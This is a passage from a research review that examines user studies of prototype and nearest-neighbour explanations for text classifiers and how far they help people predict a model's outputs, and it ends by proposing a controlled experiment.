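Das and colleagues tested whether ProtoTEx's examples help people recognise propaganda, which may matter more to someone checking news articles than how the detector works. They chose 20 sentences. The model had labelled ten "propaganda" and ten "not propaganda", and was right about five in each group. Participants from Mechanical Turk read definitions and examples of four propaganda techniques, then judged each sentence on a scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", or said they had no idea. The researchers told them that the model was wrong half the time. The study collected 540 responses across this task and a second one.

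People who saw only the sentence were right 59% of the time. Showing five random training sentences beside it lowered accuracy to 44%. An explanation can therefore beat random examples and still leave people less accurate than they would be with no explanation.

This is what happened with ProtoTEx. When the model was right half the time, people who saw its examples did better than with random ones but worse than with none. Das and colleagues also report results for other levels of model accuracy:

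| Share of model answers that were right | Correct with examples only | Correct with examples and the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 26% |
| 75% | Not stated | 67% |
| 100% | Above 59% | 84% |

Das and colleagues created these accuracy levels afterwards by subsampling the answers they had collected. For the 100% level they kept only answers about sentences that ProtoTEx had classified correctly, and for the 0% level only answers about sentences it had misclassified. For the 75% level they mixed the two in a ratio of three to one. No participant therefore used a model that was always right, which they would probably have learned to trust, or one that was always wrong, which they would probably have learned to ignore.

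Subsampling also changed which sentences people judged. Sentences that ProtoTEx classifies correctly may be easier for people too, but Das and colleagues compare every level with the same 59% baseline. Separate baselines for the correctly classified and misclassified sentences would show how much of the difference between 26% and 84% comes from the sentences.

Most of the difference probably comes from people following the model. When the model was wrong, only 26% of answers were right, so up to 74% repeated its mistake (a few of these may have been "no idea"). Most participants followed the model even though its predictions on these sentences were no better than chance and they knew how often it was wrong.

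ProtoTEx's F1 scores, 0.64 for propaganda and 0.85 for everything else, imply that it classifies about 79% of all sentences correctly. If people responded to its right and wrong answers as they did in the study, they would be correct about 72% of the time (0.79 × 84% + 0.21 × 26%). That is better than the 59% they managed alone but worse than the model's own 79%. This rough estimate assumes that the study's 20 sentences were typical, which is doubtful with so few.

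Nobody in the study saw the prediction without the examples, so the 84% might be due to the prediction alone. The results for examples without a prediction are better evidence of the examples' effect. There, the displayed sentences improved people's judgement when the model was right and worsened it when the model was wrong.

### Can people predict the model?

In their second task, Das and colleagues asked people to predict ProtoTEx's answer from the sentence and five examples, using the same scale. People were right 50% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 43.3% with random ones. Picking one of the five options at random would score 40%, because two count as correct, but picking at random among only the four that take a side would score 50%.

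ProtoTEx's examples beat random ones only because people chose "no idea" less often, 8% of the time compared with 23.3%. Of the predictions people made, 54% were right with ProtoTEx's examples (50% out of 92%) and 56% with random ones (43.3% out of 76.7%). The sample also seems to have been small. The percentages fit 60 answers per condition, which would make the difference between 50% and 43.3% correct only four answers.

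People may have largely ignored the examples. They predicted the model's answer correctly 57% of the time when the model was right and 43% when it was wrong. These rates are close to the roughly 59% and 41% expected from people who judged each sentence for themselves with the 59% accuracy of the first task. The examples may have helped so little because at least four of the five illustrate propaganda regardless of the model's answer.

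Xie and colleagues report much higher scores for Proto-lm. Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, predicted the model's answers on film review snippets (the SST-2 dataset) and on pairs of a question and a sentence that may or may not answer it (QNLI). Xie and colleagues compared the five most similar prototypes with three methods that score the input's words. LIME alters the input many times and fits a simple formula that estimates each word's effect on the output. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop estimate this effect from gradients.

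| Explanation | Model's answers predicted correctly, SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Guided Backprop | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Proto-lm's prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |

These figures are weak evidence of whether people understood the model, because the questionnaire revealed the answers. For the remark about the best Korean film of 2002, the form lists five matched reviews, each labeled positive. Participants then had to say what the model had decided, which they could do by counting the labels without reading the reviews.

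The result for random prototypes suggests that many participants counted the prototypes' labels. It is easy to tell whether a film review is favourable, and the best version of Proto-lm classifies 97.0% of SST-2 correctly, so participants who ignored the explanation and judged the reviews themselves should have matched the model most of the time. With random prototypes, they matched it only 42.3% of the time. Proto-lm has equal numbers of positive and negative prototypes, so the majority label among five random ones agrees with the model about half the time. Scores of 42.3% and 48.7% are roughly what people would get if they took their answers from the labels.

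The sample form for LIME and the gradient methods has a different question, about the main sentiment of the review, and does not mention the model's decision. Positive words are coloured green and negative words red. One group was therefore predicting the model's decisions from labelled examples, while another was classifying reviews with coloured words as a hint. Proto-lm's lead over LIME is also small, at 2.7 points. With three answers for each of 50 examples, that would be four answers out of 150.

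Xie and colleagues also measured how often people gave the true label. People were slightly less accurate when the form showed the model's output as well as the prototypes. The researchers think people were copying the model's mistakes, as in the ProtoTEx study.

### Predicting the model without being told the answer

Hase and Bansal designed their study to prevent participants from succeeding in these ways. They tested 32 undergraduates, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 responses. All the students had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted the outputs of models that classify sentences from film reviews, and others predicted the outputs of models that use tables of personal data to classify whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Everyone working with the same kind of data saw the same inputs, and the model had misclassified half of them.

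Their prototype model for reviews has 40 prototypes per class. The score for class c is the similarity to the closest prototype of that class:

score(c) = max exp(−‖e − p‖²), with the maximum taken over all prototypes p of class c

Here e is the input's embedding. The model assigns the input the class of its closest prototype. Unlike in ProSeNet, no other prototype adds to the winning score, so one example can represent all the positive evidence. The explanation shows this prototype, the class score and up to six words in the input that contributed most to the match. It does not show the closest prototype of the other class, which readers would need to judge how close the model came to choosing that class.

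In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations added and predicted the answers for the new inputs again. The new inputs never came with explanations, so participants could improve only by learning something general about the model.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true label, the model's answer and a version of the input with a few words changed. They predicted the model's answer for the changed version. The model's answer stayed the same half the time. Participants then predicted again, this time with an explanation of the original answer.

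The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Results from | Prototypes | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, both tests | +3.7 (−6.0 to 13.4) | +1.0 (−8.6 to 10.6) |
| Tables, both tests | +1.7 (−8.4 to 11.8) | +11.3 (2.4 to 20.1) |
| Forward test, both kinds of data | −2.6 (−12.2 to 7.0) | +5.7 (−3.4 to 14.8) |
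| Counterfactual test, both kinds of data | +9.5 (1.0 to 18.1) | +5.3 (−5.3 to 15.8) |

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods in two kinds of test. Prototypes raised accuracy significantly only in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032), where participants had averaged 63.1% before seeing any explanations. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, if no method had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value that low about 28% of the time. The interval for prototypes also overlaps widely with LIME's, so the study does not show that prototypes are better than LIME.

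For text alone, the gain of 3.7 points was not significant, and the interval ran from moderate harm to a large benefit. Hase and Bansal don't report text results separately for each test, but they write that prototypes did "reliably well" on counterfactual tests with both kinds of data. "Reliably" seems too strong, because some combinations of method and data had only about three full tests.

In one example, the model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and "has" with "looks". The displayed prototype described another film as not great but perfectly acceptable, and the explanation marked "but" and "funny" as important. Both words remained in the altered version, which correctly suggested that the classification would stay the same. Among the people who saw this explanation or LIME's, the number who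 predicted this correctly rose from three of six to five. The marked words may have helped more than the prototype.

In the other example, the model classified "a bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model's answer changed to negative. The prototype was praise for the director of a different film, and the explanation marked no words, so readers could not tell what would have to change in the sentence for the model's answer to change. After seeing explanations of various kinds, seven out of 13 people predicted the new answer correctly.

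Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input. The poor forward results may also be due to memory, because participants could not look back at the 16 explained inputs while making predictions, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. They also saw at most 16 of the 80 prototypes for reviews, so the test did not measure whether reading the whole set helps.

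### Ratings of explanations

Participants in the same study rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model "thought what it did". On reviews, prototypes averaged 4.45, LIME 4.78 and a combination of all the methods 4.47. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal compared each rating with whether the same person then correctly predicted the model's output on the altered text. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The ease ratings in ProtoryNet's survey are therefore poor evidence that people understood the model, although Hase and Bansal point out that their result does not prove that ratings and usefulness are unrelated.

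In *ProtoSSL* (2026), evaluators compared prototypes from two models that classify heart recordings. One model had first learned from unlabelled recordings, and evaluators preferred its prototypes although it was slightly less accurate. The study used only recordings that both models had classified correctly, so that evaluators would not simply favour the model with fewer mistakes. It therefore cannot show whether the preferred prototypes would help a doctor notice a wrong answer.

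### Studies of prototypes since 2025

Papers on learned prototypes for text often present examples instead of user studies. The main paper on *ProtoSiTex* calls its explanations "human-aligned" but describes no test in which people used them. It relies on examples and on computed measures such as coverage and fidelity. For its dataset of hotel reviews, ten trained annotators labelled each review and highlighted the words responsible for each label. Their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers could use these highlights to check whether the model links a label to the same words as people do, which would test whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it helps anyone predict what the model will do.

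Wei and colleagues use a hotel review to argue that ProtoSurE's reasoning is intuitive. The phrase "an amazing time" matches a prototype named "Overall positive experience" with a similarity of 0.81, and praise for the staff matches "Staff responsiveness" with 0.89. These matches are easy to follow, but readers least need an explanation for a favourable review with such obvious wording.

Recent studies with images are more useful models for future work on text. In *ProDG* (2026), participants rated from 1 to 5 how closely generated pictures of prototypes resembled an input image. They also chose between two explanations of the same image, one based on the classes the model ranked most likely and the other on random classes. This second task resembles the matching test for ProSeNet and has the same limitation, since participants can easily reject an explanation that obviously doesn't fit.

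*Tell me why* (2025) measured how consistently each of 77 image prototypes responded to one category, which a single displayed example cannot show. For each prototype, the researchers drew 50 random samples in which it had contributed to the model's prediction and calculated the share that belonged to the most common category. For one prototype, all the samples showed a bird's breast. For another, 82% showed a human. Applying this method to ProtoryNet would mean collecting 50 sentences that activate the prototype about money and bad service. If many of them were compliments, like the remark about the pricey but worthwhile meal, the displayed text would be a misleading summary of what the prototype responds to.

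Poché and colleagues found that language models can often predict a classifier without any explanation, so using these models in place of human participants is risky. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a human study with better controls. The researchers simulated a classifier of time series, such as sensor readings, so they knew which part of each series determined the classifier's answer. Four groups saw heatmaps that overlapped with that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each person predicted the classifier's answer 20 times with feedback and then 20 times without. The main measure was the share of the last 20 predictions that were correct.

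A similar experiment could test the texts displayed for prototypes. One group would see the training text closest to each prototype, and the other groups would see texts progressively further from it, all with the same label and of similar length. If people predicted the model's outputs equally well in every group, they would be learning from the labels and not from the content of the texts.

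## User studies of retrieved training texts, and direct comparisons

Most studies of retrieved training texts have tested whether the texts help people make their own decisions, such as whether a hotel review is fake. Researchers have recorded which explanations people prefer, how often they decide correctly and how often they follow the classifier when it is wrong. None of these studies measured simulatability, meaning how well people can predict a text classifier's output from its retrieved neighbours.

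### Which explanations people prefer

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked 455 people on Mechanical Turk which of two explanations of a neural network's answer was better. Each question showed the input, the answer and both explanations. Separate surveys covered photographs, tweets, spoken words and heart recordings. One type of explanation showed the training examples closest to the input, measured by cosine similarity in one of the network's later layers.

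When offered training examples, participants chose them 89.6% of the time for photographs, 84.8% for heart recordings and 70.9% for spoken words, but only 43.7% for tweets. For tweets they preferred LIME (70.4%) and SHAP (59.9%), which both score the input's words. Only Anchor, which names a few words that are enough to determine the classifier's answer, was chosen less often than the examples (25.8%).

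These rates also depend on the rival methods. For sound and heart recordings, those methods highlighted stretches of a waveform, sometimes silent or flat ones, and LIME was not an option. For tweets, they highlighted words whose sentiment people could judge at once. Jeyakumar and colleagues add that the nearest tweets could seem unrelated to the input. In their printed example, a tweet about cooking with somebody is matched with tweets about jogging and shopping with somebody, which does little to explain why the network called it positive. The survey did not test what participants had learned about the network, and in the study by Hase and Bansal, people's ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them.

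### Whether people make better decisions

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes written by paid workers. A linear classifier based on word counts labeled about 87% of the reviews correctly. Each condition had 80 participants from Mechanical Turk, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer. In one condition, participants also saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake from the training data.

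| Shown with the review | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two training reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and a heatmap of important words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Without the label, seeing the two training reviews did not significantly improve participants' performance, although these participants took the longest, 14.4 minutes on average. They had to decide which of the two reviews was more like the new one, and people who can't recognise a fake probably don't know which similarities matter.

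With the label, the training reviews raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, but this doesn't show that people used them to judge the classifier. If participants follow the label a share f of the time, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy is

0.87f + 0.13(1 − f)

An accuracy of 61.9% corresponds to f ≈ 66%, and 69.7% to f ≈ 77%, so the whole gain could come from people following the classifier more often. Lai and Tan found that the training reviews increased trust. People followed correct labels somewhat more than incorrect ones, but the difference was not significant in this condition. Even a heatmap that highlighted random words raised trust significantly. The study had no condition with two random reviews, which would have shown whether the content of the training reviews mattered.

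*What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) tested a system in which the retrieved text determines the answer. In the quiz game Quizbowl, a question appears word by word, from hard clues to easy ones, and players try to answer as early as possible. The system, which acts as the players' computer partner, searches Wikipedia pages and earlier questions for the most relevant document and answers with its label, much like a kNN classifier with k = 1. The study randomly varied which of three aids the players saw: a list of guesses with scores, excerpts from the retrieved documents, and highlighting of important words in the question. The analysis covers 1,983 answers from 30 quiz enthusiasts and 600 from 30 novices.

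After allowing for players' skill and question difficulty, Feng and Boyd-Graber found that novices benefited most from the excerpts and enthusiasts from the highlighting. The excerpts appear under the computer's best guess, so part of their benefit may come from seeing that guess. But the list of guesses also shows it and helped novices less, which suggests that the text of the excerpts helped too. With the aids, novices answered about as early as enthusiasts but were right less often, so they seem to have trusted the computer too much.

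Much can depend on the wording of an excerpt, as two questions show. One question was about an essay by a man who refused to pay a poll tax. Three enthusiasts saw an excerpt about Thoreau's refusal and answered correctly before the halfway point. Without the excerpt, the earliest correct answer came after 72% of the question. For the other question, the excerpt included a statement that a preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". Three enthusiasts rejected the correct answer, Copernicus, perhaps because of the "not".

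Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, used training reviews to explain what a classifier had learned about a single word. In reviews of car products, for example, "fit" counts towards "negative" because customers mention it mainly when something did not fit. Three hundred participants were split into six groups with different tools and judged which sentiment such words predict. People who saw only a pie chart of the positive and negative training reviews containing the word could judge this correctly but did not find the chart helpful or trustworthy. Reading actual reviews helped people explain why the word had its effect, and they did best when the chart was combined with either reviews or common phrases. The program always showed 25 positive and 25 negative reviews, so participants could not tell from the reviews alone which sentiment was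 more common.

### Whether people follow wrong answers

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on wrong predictions. Half of its 26 participants read online biographies and guessed each person's profession from five options. The other half predicted incomes from census data. Most participants had graduate degrees, and many knew machine learning well.

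For the biographies, the classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The example-based explanation showed the two training biographies with the most similar word counts, each with its true profession and the classifier's prediction for it. Copying the true profession of the nearest biography would have been right only 60% of the time. Participants first judged 16 biographies unaided. They then thought aloud as they judged the same 16 with the classifier's predictions, eight with LIME and eight with the training biographies. The classifier was wrong about six of the 16. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Chen and colleagues report.

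| Help | Correct when the classifier was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| Prediction and LIME | 89% | 23% | 64% |
| Prediction and two training biographies | 85% | 49% | 71% |

When the classifier was right, people made better decisions with either explanation than they had alone. When it was wrong, people with LIME did much worse than they had alone, while people with training biographies did about as well as before. The overall difference between the two explanations is only seven answers out of 104, and Chen and colleagues treat their statistics as exploratory. The study also can't show how people would have done with the prediction alone, because it didn't test that.

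The biographies' text may have helped less than the record of the classifier's mistakes printed beside it. In 10 of the 39 decisions about wrong predictions, the classifier had also been wrong about both training biographies. Participants had been right in eight of these 10 without the explanation and were right in nine with it. In the other 29, the number of right answers fell from 12 to 10. The classifier was never wrong about both training biographies when its prediction for the new one was correct, so two mistakes were a reliable warning. Users would not get this warning from a system that showed the same texts without the classifier's earlier predictions.

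The text did help in some cases. One participant rejected the prediction "teacher" because both training biographies described professors and, like the new one, mentioned "sophisticated" art venues. In the interviews covering both tasks, 11 people preferred LIME, 10 preferred the examples and five had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred LIME had made better decisions with the examples.

Results from experiments with images are less favourable. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw examples were less likely to stick to their own judgement when they should have. The paper warns that good examples can be deceptive. The choice of examples may explain some of the disagreement between studies. If every example comes from the predicted class, none supports a different answer. *PCNN*, also about images, reports that showing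 neighbours from several probable classes reduced over-reliance compared with showing neighbours from only the most probable class. The training biographies could also contradict the prediction, since they could come from any profession. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that examples did not help in an earlier study because it showed only ones that the model had classified correctly.

### Neighbours chosen for more than closeness

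A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that showed people whole training texts beside a text classifier's output. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) tests people on a classifier that sorts textbook passages into history and computer science, but it explains each answer with five important words.

The closest recent experiment on how to choose neighbours tested script recognition. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed 98 English speakers 36 images of handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India, and asked them whether a network had read each digit correctly. It had misread half of them. Beside each digit, participants saw three training images of the predicted class. One group saw the nearest neighbours, and the other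 saw images chosen as typical of the class.

To find typical images, the program first builds a median image P of the class, pixel by pixel. It also works out which regions of the image matter most for recognising the class. It then gives each candidate image N the score

L = ρ · Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

and shows the three with the lowest scores. Each mask Mᵢ keeps only the pixels of one important region, and ρ is a constant. The input does not appear in this formula. If the program ranks the whole class, as one passage of the paper states, every input with the same predicted label gets the same three images. Elsewhere the paper describes a nearest-neighbour search that picks the candidates first, which would let the images vary.

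| | Nearest neighbours | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the input | 4.92 | 6.87 |
| Average distance from the median image | 5.55 | 4.14 |
| Rated correctness of misread digits (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rated correctness of correctly read digits (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Judgements that were right | 65% | 70% |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The typical images were further from the input, yet they helped people notice more of the network's mistakes in less time. This is probably because a misread digit's nearest neighbour in the wrong class is the one that makes the mistake look most plausible, while typical images make the mismatch easier to see. People did not rate the typical images as more helpful or trust the system more.

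ProtoTEx displays something close to a small set of typical examples that recurs across inputs, so this result is a reason to doubt that the closest text is always the best one to show. The effect may be weaker for reviews, because Ford and Keane's participants could not read Kannada, whereas anyone who reads English can tell a complaint from praise without seeing typical examples.

### Why existing controls do not settle the comparison

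The search also found no experiment in which comparable readers saw both retrieved neighbours and the texts displayed for learned prototypes, for the same inputs and model. The search was not exhaustive, so such an experiment may exist.

The prototype studies did not compare prototypes with retrieved neighbours as explanations. Das and colleagues compared ProtoTEx's examples with random training sentences, which almost any sensible selection method should beat. They used KNN-BART only to compare classification scores, although they could also have shown participants the neighbours it found. Hong and colleagues compared ProtoryNet with ProSeNet, which also learns prototypes. Hase and Bansal tested their prototype model against methods that score words, state rules or show edited inputs.

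Studies of both kinds included LIME, but their results can't be used to compare training texts with prototypes indirectly. People's decisions were correct 7 percentage points more often with the training biographies than with LIME. With Hase and Bansal's prototypes, people's predictions of the model for film reviews improved by 2.7 points more than with LIME. The first figure measures how often people found the right answer, while the second measures how well they predicted the model's answer, right or wrong. The studies also used different texts, models and participants.

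### An experiment that would separate the effects

Retrieved neighbours and prototype texts can differ in length, closeness to the input and whether the classifier used them to make its decision. A useful experiment would vary each of these while holding the other two constant.

Researchers could build two classifiers on one frozen encoder. Each would label an input by a vote among the three closest vectors, but one would search all the training texts and the other only a small set of learned prototypes. Projecting the prototypes onto training texts after the last training step would reduce the mapping gap to zero. Three texts with their labels would then show the complete vote of either classifier. The components already exist. *Wrapper Boxes* fits kNN to a network's embeddings, and Hase and Bansal froze the encoder of a prototype model for one of their conditions.

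Participants would see three training texts as the explanation for each review and take the counterfactual test, in which prototypes had helped before. The researchers would use only reviews and edits on which both classifiers agree, so that every group would have the same questions and correct answers. Half of the edits would change the label. All three texts would have the predicted label, so no group could learn more than another by counting labels.

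| Displayed texts | Distance from the input | Did they vote? |
|---|---|---|
| The three nearest training texts | Small | Yes, in the first classifier |
| The next three training texts | Almost as small | No |
| The texts of the three nearest prototypes | Larger | Yes, in the second classifier |
| Other training texts, equally far from the input | Larger | No |

Comparing the first two rows with the last two would show the effect of closeness, and comparing the texts used in the decision with those that were not would show the effect of being used. The texts in the last row should be as typical of their class as the prototype texts, because typicality alone may help, as it did with the Kannada digits. A baseline group would see no texts.

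To test the effect of text length, the researchers would build each classifier twice, once with single-sentence reviews to retrieve from and once with reviews of about 100 words. They would keep only inputs whose retrieved short and long texts are at similar distances from the input. They could not simply cut long reviews down to one sentence, because that would change their embeddings. The experiment should also record how long people spend, since three long reviews take about 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, while three 15-word sentences take about 11 seconds.

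Four kinds of display, each in two lengths, plus a group without texts make nine groups. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points at around 60% accuracy requires about 1,500 answers on each side of a comparison. Each comparison is between four groups and four others, so each group needs about 375 answers, or 12 people who answer 32 questions each. The nine groups therefore need 108 people, and somewhat more in practice because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Hase and Bansal had only 223 answers for prototypes on text.

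A second set of edits could test more directly whether the vote matters. The researchers would choose edits that the two classifiers label differently, and on which people shown no texts side with each classifier equally often. If people shown the nearest training texts then sided with the first classifier, and people shown prototype texts sided with the second, each group would have learned something specific to the classifier that used its texts. If both groups answered alike, the vote would have made no detectable difference to readers. If only length mattered in the main test, a retrieval system could gain the same benefit by storing single sentences.
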